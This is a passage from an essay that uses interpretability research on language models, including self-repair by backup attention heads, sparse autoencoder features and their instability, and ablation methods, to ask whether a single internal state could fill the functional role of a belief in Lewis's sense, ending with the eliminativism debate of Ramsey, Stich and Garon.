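A component may contribute to a model's answer even if ablating it leaves the answer unchanged, because another component may have made up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Under Lewis's definition, two components that can do the same job might both occupy the same role.

### The circuit that picks a name

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from the output to find which heads produce the name. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and three groups carry out the main steps:

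1. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. They then ablated all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, at the same time, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, far less than expected from removing these heads.

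After the ablation, other heads supplied the name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to "John". The negative name movers, a separate group that normally lowers the score of the correct name, lowered it less after the ablation.

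### Partial and noisy repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not come to depend on any of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. After some removals, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the model's leading answer, also lowered it less. When middle layers were removed, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

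Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while models read ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right next word and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, though on some tokens the score of the right word rose after the removal. The amount of repair varied so much from one token to the next that they doubted it had a single explanation.

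Rushing and Nanda identified two reasons why removing an attention head can lower a score by less than the head contributed. The first is that a transformer divides its activations by a number proportional to their overall size before it computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so this step enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The second is that a small number of neurons cancel part of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

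### Redundancy in larger models

The name task also shows how repair changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran it on six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had together contributed 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network added back about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5-logit loss reached the output.

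One reason is that the largest model has less suppression to release. Heads that suppress the leading answer subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. The largest model still has backup heads, but the response is spread across more of them. It takes 34 heads to account for 90 percent of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

In another test on the largest model, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.85 logits and held selected backup heads at their original outputs. The loss at the output rose from 0.58 to 0.88, so those heads had been making up for part of the removal. Yet the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07. Some of their changes may cancel others, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

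Ablation in a larger model is therefore more informative, but it can still understate a component's importance, and dozens of small contributions are harder to find than one backup head. This matters for a negative result in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how four models represent animacy, the difference between living and non-living things. After the researchers removed the circuit they had found, they searched the rest of the network again and found no compact replacement. They acknowledge that redundancy could be spread over many more components than their search would detect.

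### Taking over or letting go

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair was already going on before the removal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these core neurons by degrees. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict, and found that it roughly followed a straight line:

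E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

With invented values of 0.1 for own_r and −0.5 for γ_r, the component contributes −0.4 normally, 0.1 at the halfway point and 0.6 at λ = −1. The slope is the same throughout, so the component always opposes the core neuron, and its contribution rises as the core neuron is weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Someone who saw only the first and last values might mistake it for a backup that had switched on.

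Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads from the name circuit. Seven of them followed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

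The straight line is good evidence against a backup component that stays off until the main one fails, but weaker evidence that repair consists only of removing an opposing effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backup name movers together contributed 0.57 to the right answer before the three name movers were removed and 1.68 after. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57. The increase was not mainly a result of rescaling, since the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance when the researchers fixed the normalisation.

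### Three kinds of redundancy

Copying a name is a much simpler task than playing the role of belief, but a state that records whether the bridge is closed could have the same kind of backup components.

The model might have two states that each fill the whole belief role, which is the only one of the three arrangements that threatens the idea of a single occupant. Each state would respond to the evidence, lead to the conclusion about the bus and guide the choice of route, even without the other. This is Lewis's case in which the detective's story is equally true of two sets of conspirators, so "belief" would name nothing on his 1972 view and be ambiguous on his later one.

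The model might instead have one occupant of the role and a spare. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates when the first is removed. Lewis's definition supports the first answer, because it concerns typical causes and effects. A spare that would guide the route only after damage does not typically guide it, so it is not a second occupant. It might become the occupant in the damaged model, and Lewis could accept this as easily as he accepts that pain is one state in humans and another in Martians.

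Finally, two components might be parts of one state. If both write to the same direction in the residual stream and later layers respond to the total, then the total plays the role of a belief or desire, and neither component does so alone. Counting them as one state is more than a choice of label, because the rest of the network uses them together.

The existing evidence fits the spare and the shared state better than two full occupants. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in more general text, so these heads are active even when nothing has been removed. They also copied the name in the original task when the researchers gave them the activations that the name movers normally receive. Which heads copy the name therefore depends partly on the input, much as a switch determines which register holds the carried number in Lewis's calculators.

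The two core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found in each of three models look more like parts of one state. Changing both affected the later components more than changing either one, and small changes to both had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A counterweight doesn't fill the role at all, because it normally opposes the verdict that the core supports.

### An example with two components

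A small example shows how to tell the three arrangements apart. Let e be 1 if the prompt says that the bridge is closed and 0 if it says that the bridge is open. Two components, x and y, lead to a score, and the model recommends the ferry if the score is positive and the bridge if it is negative. The three networks are:

- Two full occupants: x = e, y = e, and the score is 2 × (the larger of x and y) − 0.5.
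- An occupant and a spare: x = e, y = e(1 − x), and the score is 2(x + y) − 0.5.
- One state in two parts: x = e, y = e, and the score is x + y − 0.5.

The spare is a version of the self-repair in McGrath and colleagues' own toy model. It is 0 as long as x does its job and becomes 1 when x fails. Suppose that the prompt reports a closed bridge. Removing a component means setting it to 0, which is also its value when the bridge is open. The scores are:

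| Intervention | Two full occupants | Occupant and spare | One state in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove x | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove y | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove x and hold y at its original value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Removing one component without holding the other never changes the recommended route, so a researcher who recorded only the route would wrongly conclude that x doesn't matter in any of the three networks. In the network with a spare, x is the only occupant, but removing it doesn't change even the score unless the researcher stops y from responding. Removing both components shows that the pair matters, but gives the same result in every network. Removing x while holding y at its original value is the only test in the table that gives each network a different score.

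A dormant backup component is hard to detect in the intact model, where its activation is 0 and removing it alone changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact model, including these two.

### Telling a backup from scattered roles

When one component controls two outputs, a backup for just one of them can make it look as if separate components control each. Suppose component x controls both the route and the answer about the bus, but component y can also supply the bus answer. Removing x changes the route but not the bus answer, which is also what would happen if x controlled only the route and y controlled only the bus answer. Removing both components changes both outputs in either case, so that test doesn't distinguish the two.

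Reversing the experiment distinguishes these possibilities. The researcher removes both components, then restores x to its original value while keeping y at 0. If x is a common occupant, both the route and the bus answer return, whereas only the route returns if the roles are scattered. Restoring a dormant spare would bring back neither, because the restored value comes from the undamaged run, when the spare was inactive.

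Noising disrupts a normal run, while denoising repairs a disrupted one, as Meng and colleagues did when they traced facts. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), when either of two parallel components is enough to produce an output, noising finds only the output, while denoising finds all the components. When the output needs every component in a chain, noising finds all the components and denoising finds only the output. Testing whether a role has a common occupant therefore requires both methods.

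Finding backup components requires choosing which components to change together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that either-or connections typically link backup paths for the same function, but that trying every combination of components is impractical. Even GPT-2 small, with only 144 attention heads, has 487,344 possible sets of three. Wang and colleagues instead built sets one head at a time, looking for those whose removal exposed differences between the full model and their circuit. Removing some of these sets from both left their outputs up to 3.09 logits apart, so the circuit was incomplete even with the backup heads included.

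Gong and colleagues' method starts by removing a set of components that the researcher already suspects. It then removes each remaining head in turn and ranks the heads by how much more their removal matters than it did in the intact model. On the name task, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40 percent when they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method finds backups for a particular set. It also chose better than random selection in eight other models. Across twelve further tests, its scores only weakly matched directly measured repair, with an average rank agreement of 0.12.

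For a belief about the bridge, a researcher could swap the candidate state from "closed" to "open", look for components whose influence on the bus answer or the route has grown, and swap those too. The set of swapped components has to stay small, because swapping every activation would change both outputs in any network. The test also requires that restoring only the candidate to "closed", with the backups still swapped, brings back both the original bus answer and the original route.

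## Sparse dictionaries and the choice of which feature is the belief

Attention heads and neurons are parts that a network's designers chose, and a belief may not correspond to any one of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that such mixtures may result from superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. Several thousand directions can't all be at right angles in a space of 512 dimensions, so they interfere with one another. The network can tolerate this if only a few properties are present at a time.

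If researchers could recover these directions, they would have a list of the things a model represents and could look for beliefs on it. This works only if different attempts produce the same list.

### Learning a dictionary of features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. An encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

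f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. TopK, a common variant, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest numbers in f. A transcoder has a similar design but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder to replace the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

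*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with colours and shapes to show what the penalty can do. Suppose a network represents a blue square as the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary with both features rebuilds the activation exactly, with f = 1 for each, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a single "blue square" feature also rebuilds it exactly, with one activation of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If the dictionary is large enough, the penalty therefore favours nine features for the combinations of three colours and three shapes over six features for the colours and shapes themselves.

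Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Many features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. For example, one responded to Arabic script. Setting a feature to a high value made the model write matching text. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar success, and features became a standard unit for describing what a model represents.

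Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They noted that dictionary training does not use a feature's effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as an independent check. Training therefore does not favour features that play the role of a belief in Lewis's definition, and any feature it finds is only a candidate for a belief.

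### Splitting and absorption

The features depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 features had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The researchers could see no rule for the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. Splitting a feature in this way can therefore uncover real distinctions, but it does not produce a strict hierarchy, because some features merge as the dictionary grows.

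Splitting can cause problems if the finer features don't together replace the coarse one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a general feature often stays in the dictionary but develops gaps. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines the accuracy of its detections with the share of S words it finds). But it was inactive on "short", where a feature for "short" was active instead.

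The "short" feature's direction had a small component along the S direction found by a linear probe. This component was about a fifth as large as the S feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had a far larger effect on the model's spelling answer than ablating any other feature. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction before the ablation.

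Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it happens for the same reason as in the blue square example. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S, so using one feature for both properties is sparser than using two. They found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

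Absorption could make a single belief look like several mechanisms. Suppose a feature for "the capital of France is Paris" is inactive in texts about the French president's residence because a feature for the building encodes the fact there. Ablating the first feature would change the model's answer about the capital but not its conclusions about the president. A researcher might infer two mechanisms, although later layers might read the same direction in both cases.

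### Different sizes and different seeds

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. They tested completeness by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in a 768-feature dictionary. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

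To test whether features can be broken into simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. On average it used four pieces per feature, and these explained 55 percent of the variation in the directions. So larger dictionaries contain features that are partly combinations of simpler ones, though the unexplained 45 percent may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The researchers recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

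Even at a fixed dictionary size, the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other dictionary. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, and 30 percent with 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation is not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

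Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature returns. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5 percent. They also compared several designs:

| Design | Average number of active features | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
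|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of f | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable design reconstructs the activations least well. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 percent of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. But removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words.

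### The case for stable units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries can be unstable even if the underlying features are fixed. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, and that the texts cover a wide enough range of combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K of them for some texts. Under further assumptions, as dictionaries grow, they recover the most common features first and keep them.

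They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Some general features faded as the dictionary grew and then returned at larger sizes. A feature for words starting with "a" did this, but the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once. Some splitting may therefore come from limiting dictionaries to too few active features.

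This is the best evidence against the view that features are arbitrary, but it is less help in deciding which feature is a particular belief. The theory guarantees recovery only for common features, and few texts are about the capital of France. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 percent, and a feature for one fact would probably be rarer than either. The experiments also used embedding models, which don't write text, so they could not test whether a stable feature guides inference or choice.

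Other researchers try to make dictionaries more consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests a method called ConSDL on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and reports that the method reproduces groups of similar features more consistently across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built new dictionaries from those most likely to recur, with little loss of accuracy. Reproducible features are easier to study, but they are not necessarily the units the model uses. For example, the "blue square" feature might appear in every run because the same penalty favours it.

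### Comparisons with linear probes

A linear probe avoids the choice of dictionary because the researcher supplies labelled examples of the property. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no autoencoder's features identified first letters as well as linear probes did. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviews a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B. Probes on dictionary features seemed to do better when they combined information from many tokens, but their lead shrank when the researchers compared them with ordinary probes that could also combine tokens. The review warns against generalising because studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

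A single feature can do much worse than a linear probe. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in reconstructed angles with an AUROC of 0.925, while no individual feature passed the tests for that task. A different encoder design can narrow such gaps. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that an encoder for Qwen3-8B that scores features by angle raised the average accuracy of the best single feature from 0.667 to about 0.81 on eight classification tasks. Both encoders reconstructed almost equally well, so reconstruction quality alone doesn't determine which features a dictionary contains.

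Probing can't determine which state is the belief either, because a probe finds a direction for whatever property the researcher labels, at whatever level of detail. Probing for truth, for example, found directions that differed in how generally they applied.

### One belief and five features

The following example is invented. A small dictionary has one feature for "the capital of France is Paris", with direction v. A larger dictionary trained on the same activations has five. They respond to plain statements of the fact, quiz questions about capitals, news about the French government, directions to embassies, and the same fact written in French. Their directions are

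gᵢ = 0.8v + 0.6uᵢ, for i = 1 to 5

where v and all the uᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each of the five has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v, so under the usual threshold of 0.7 each counts as the same feature as the old one. But the similarity between any two of them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so no two of them count as the same feature. Matching by a threshold therefore can't tell us which of the five is the old belief.

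The five features would be rival candidates for the belief if each could play the belief's whole role without the others, as in Lewis's case of two sets of conspirators. This is unlikely, because the quiz feature is presumably inactive when the model plans a trip to an embassy.

Each feature adds 0.8 to the total along v for every unit of its activation. If later layers respond to that total, the features would be parts of one state, or different ways of producing it.

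The uᵢ would be finer beliefs if later layers used them to draw different conclusions. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French government is in Paris" are different propositions, and a model could accept one and not the other. A country's capital and its seat of government can differ, as in the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam but the government sits in The Hague.

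To tell these cases apart, a researcher could remove the component along v from the activations and ask the model to name the capital, say where the French parliament meets, and choose a destination for an embassy appointment, then repeat the test for each uᵢ. If removing v disrupts all three answers and removing any single uᵢ disrupts none, the five are ways of producing one state. If removing the uᵢ of the government feature disrupts only the answer about parliament, that feature carries a belief of its own. The same model could have both the general belief and the more specific ones, as a person can.

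None of these features has to be a belief. Most texts that mention that Paris is the capital of France also assert it, so the representation of the proposition and whatever marks it as true usually occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, a method that only reconstructs activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. A dictionary might therefore combine the proposition and its acceptance as true into one feature, which might behave differently when someone asks the model to imagine a different capital.

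### The occupant as a region

One reply is that the occupant is a region of activation space, and each feature is only a label for part of it. The five directions gᵢ span a five-dimensional subspace, and their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with v, so the small dictionary's feature is a good summary of the group. This reply fits Lewis's comparison of belief to a map, which people can divide into pieces in many ways.

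Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run found a different set. In GPT-2, the unstable features also covered roughly the same space from run to run.

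But that space is far too large to be one belief. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, was 59 to 65 percent of the full dimension, which would be about 450 to 500 dimensions in a residual stream of 768. The result shows that a region can be more reproducible than its features, but it doesn't show that there is a reproducible region for the capital of France. Researchers can use learned alignments to search for such a region directly, but a region that is too large may contain one state for inference and another for choice.

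### Effects as the guide to the right grain

Another reply is that causal effects should determine the size of the unit. On Lewis's definition, the right unit would be the smallest state that evidence sets and that changes the answer, inferences and choices together. Chanin and colleagues' test on "short" shows that this unit can be smaller than a feature, because the part of the "short" feature that mattered for spelling was its component along the S direction.

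*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports that the location of causal effects was stable across retrained networks, while the dictionary features varied across autoencoders trained on the same network. This is encouraging but limited, because the two results come from different comparisons.

Which feature counts as the belief depends on which effects a researcher measures. If the only question is the name of the capital, v may seem to be the whole belief. Adding questions about parliament and embassies may reveal finer states, and enough questions could split any state. Common sense sets a limit, because a further division matters only if it corresponds to a difference in what someone could reasonably believe. The location of the government is such a difference, but whether a text states the fact in English or French is not.

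### Indeterminate reference

The last reply is that there may be no fact about which unit the word "belief" refers to. Lewis's later view allows for this. Peng and colleagues' theorem would rule out much of this indeterminacy if its assumptions held, but nobody has shown that they hold for language models.

Some indeterminacy would be harmless. If editing v and editing the average of the five features had the same effects on every answer, it would not matter which of them we called the belief.

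Other cases are harder, as a calculation that Peng and colleagues use for a general feature and a more specific one shows. Let a general feature for Paris have direction a and activation z, and let a feature for Paris as the capital have direction b and activation y, with the second active only when the first is. Then, for any λ of 0 or more,

za + yb = (z + λy)a + y(b − λa)

Both sides describe the same activation with two features, which are active on the same texts in both descriptions. But if z and y are both 1 and λ is 0.5, removing the capital feature leaves 1a under the left description and 1.5a under the right one. Two researchers could agree about every activation in the unedited network and about when the supposed belief is present, but get different answers from the model after removing it. To compare their experiments, they would have to report how they changed the activations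 as well as the name of the feature they removed.

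## What follows if no single state fills the roles

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory works like a certain kind of connectionist model, there are no such things as beliefs. Connectionist models were small neural networks that some psychologists were proposing as theories of the mind. Researchers face a similar question if they search a language model for beliefs and find that different states fill different parts of the role, but concluding that the model has no beliefs is only one of the possible answers.

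### What common sense is committed to

Ramsey and colleagues hold that common sense is committed to what they call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are also semantically interpretable, since people predict what a belief will do from its content. Someone who thinks that snow in the mountains delays the train, and learns that it has snowed there, will typically expect the train to be late. Finally, beliefs are causally active, because they produce other beliefs and eventually behaviour.

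Common sense also assumes that we can ask which belief led someone to a conclusion and get an answer. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact shows that the butler is lying, but Clouseau may have used only the one about the train to reach that conclusion, even though he could have used the one about the hotel.

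### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show how a network could violate these assumptions. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Half of the input units coded a subject, such as dogs, and the other half coded a property, such as having fur. They trained the network on 16 propositions until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

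The network stores all this in 73 weights and biases. Many of them contribute to every answer, and each contributes to many answers. No part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur" alone, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular answer. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but no particular difference corresponded to the extra belief. They conclude that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, so the set of them would be a mere list of alternatives, like Lewis's two ways of cooking meat.

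The comparison with Network B is the weaker part of the argument. Networks trained separately can differ almost everywhere even when they learn the same things, as sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds do. To isolate the effect of one more belief, a researcher would have to add it to Network A and see what else changed.

Ramsey and colleagues' thesis is also conditional. They argue that beliefs do not exist if distributed networks of this sort are the best theory of human memory and compete with other psychological theories instead of describing how the brain implements them. They do not argue that this condition holds, and thought it too early to tell. They accept that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can instead reject the networks as a theory of memory. There is no doubt that a network is the right theory of a language model, because the model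 is a network. The open question is whether it lacks separable beliefs.

### Distributed, but perhaps still separable

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) identifies a gap in the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. From the premise that no distinct part of the network represents a proposition, they infer that the network's representation of it has no effects. This follows only if a representation needs a part of its own to have effects, and they don't argue for that. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if the chemical structures that make it up are not a natural unit in biochemistry.

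Her comparison removes the need to find a belief in one place in the model, but it helps less if different states play different parts of the belief's role. A gene is a single thing in genetics. If one state in a model controlled its answer about the bus and another controlled its choice of route, and a researcher could change each without the other, there would be two things where we would ordinarily expect one belief.

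Forster and Saidel attack the same step. They take the 1990 argument to assume that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded there is active too. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* they present a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. The counterexample succeeds only if the same features of the network are both distributed and separable.

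Two memories can be stored in the same weights and still be deleted separately, as an invented example with two weights shows. Let the output be w · k, where k is a pair of numbers that represents a question. Question 1 is k₁ = (1, 1), with the stored answer 2, and question 2 is k₂ = (1, −1), with the stored answer 4. The weights w = (3, −1) give both answers, since 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and each weight contributes to both. Subtracting (1, 1) from the weights leaves (2, −2), which gives 0 for question 1 and still gives 4 for question 2.

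The weight change works because the input vectors for the two questions are at right angles. Network A's inputs are not at right angles, because the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each contain eight 1s and share six of them. A similar change to the input weights for the first proposition would shift what the hidden units receive for the second by 6/8, or 75 percent, as much. The degree to which a network's beliefs can come and go one at a time therefore depends on how distinct their representations are.

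### What has changed since 1990

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering their networks store propositions separately, in some way nobody had noticed, would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to critics to show that this was likely. Interpretability researchers have since found interpretable states with causal effects, such as the board state in Othello-GPT, in much larger networks. These findings rule out the general claim that trained networks have no interpretable, causally active parts.

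These findings do not yet show that language models have discrete beliefs. Knowledge editing comes closest to testing for them, since it tries to change one fact in a network and leave the rest alone, just as Henry's nap made him forget one fact and nothing else. But the edits often disturbed other facts about the same subject. Egan points out that beliefs never come and go entirely alone, since someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also stops believing that nobody can currently reach them by phone. A test of discreteness should therefore allow changes in whatever follows from the edited fact and count only other changes as damage.

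Ramsey and colleagues also rejected the idea that a pattern of activation could be a belief. They argued that a network has only one pattern at a time, but this objection no longer has force, because one pattern can contain many directions at once. They also argued that a pattern lasts only while the network processes the relevant input, whereas people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. This objection still applies to language models, whose activations do not outlast the text they are processing. In response, Egan explains standing beliefs by a network's learning history and weights, and the beliefs at work on a given occasion by its current activations. She notes that theories on which the mind manipulates symbols need a similar division, because they posit too few stored symbols to cover everything a person believes.

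The remaining question is which belief Clouseau used. Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, proposed asking what a person would have done without a given belief. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called without the belief about the crash, but would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this test fails when a conclusion has two sufficient grounds. If Clouseau had lacked the belief about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion, even though he actually relied on the belief about the train.

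Backup attention heads cause the same problem for ablation, and the remedy is the same. A researcher would remove the belief about the train while holding the state for the hotel at the inactive value it had in the original run. If the inference then fails, Clouseau was relying on the belief about the train. The experiment assumes that the two beliefs are separable states. Ramsey and colleagues deny this of their own networks, but a researcher can test it in a language model.

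### From a mistaken theory to no beliefs

Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs or desires, just as there are no witches and no phlogiston. Suppose that careful searches of a language model, with backups held fixed, found the roles of belief and desire only scattered across different states. Common-sense psychology would then be a poor theory of that model, but Ramsey and colleagues recognise that this alone is not enough for eliminativism, because a bad theory can be about real things. Ptolemy's theory of the planets was wrong, for example, but the planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues would conclude that the old theory's objects do not exist only if the new theory contained nothing sufficiently like them, and they admit that this is a judgement call.

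Stich soon came to doubt that the judgement has a right answer. On a simple description theory, a word refers to whatever fits nearly everything a theory claims about it. Read strictly, this makes eliminativism trivially true, since every theory contains some mistakes. On the rival view, held by the philosopher William Lycan, "belief" refers to a natural kind that people understand only dimly and that could turn out to have few of the properties they ascribe to it. It is then hard to see how anything could show that beliefs don't exist, and even phlogiston might turn out to be oxygen. Stich thinks that people's intuitions about reference give no clear answer when a theory is badly wrong, so "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false. He adds that even a definite answer would matter little, because ordinary reference is only one of many ways of matching words to things, and we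 favour it merely because it is the one we already use.

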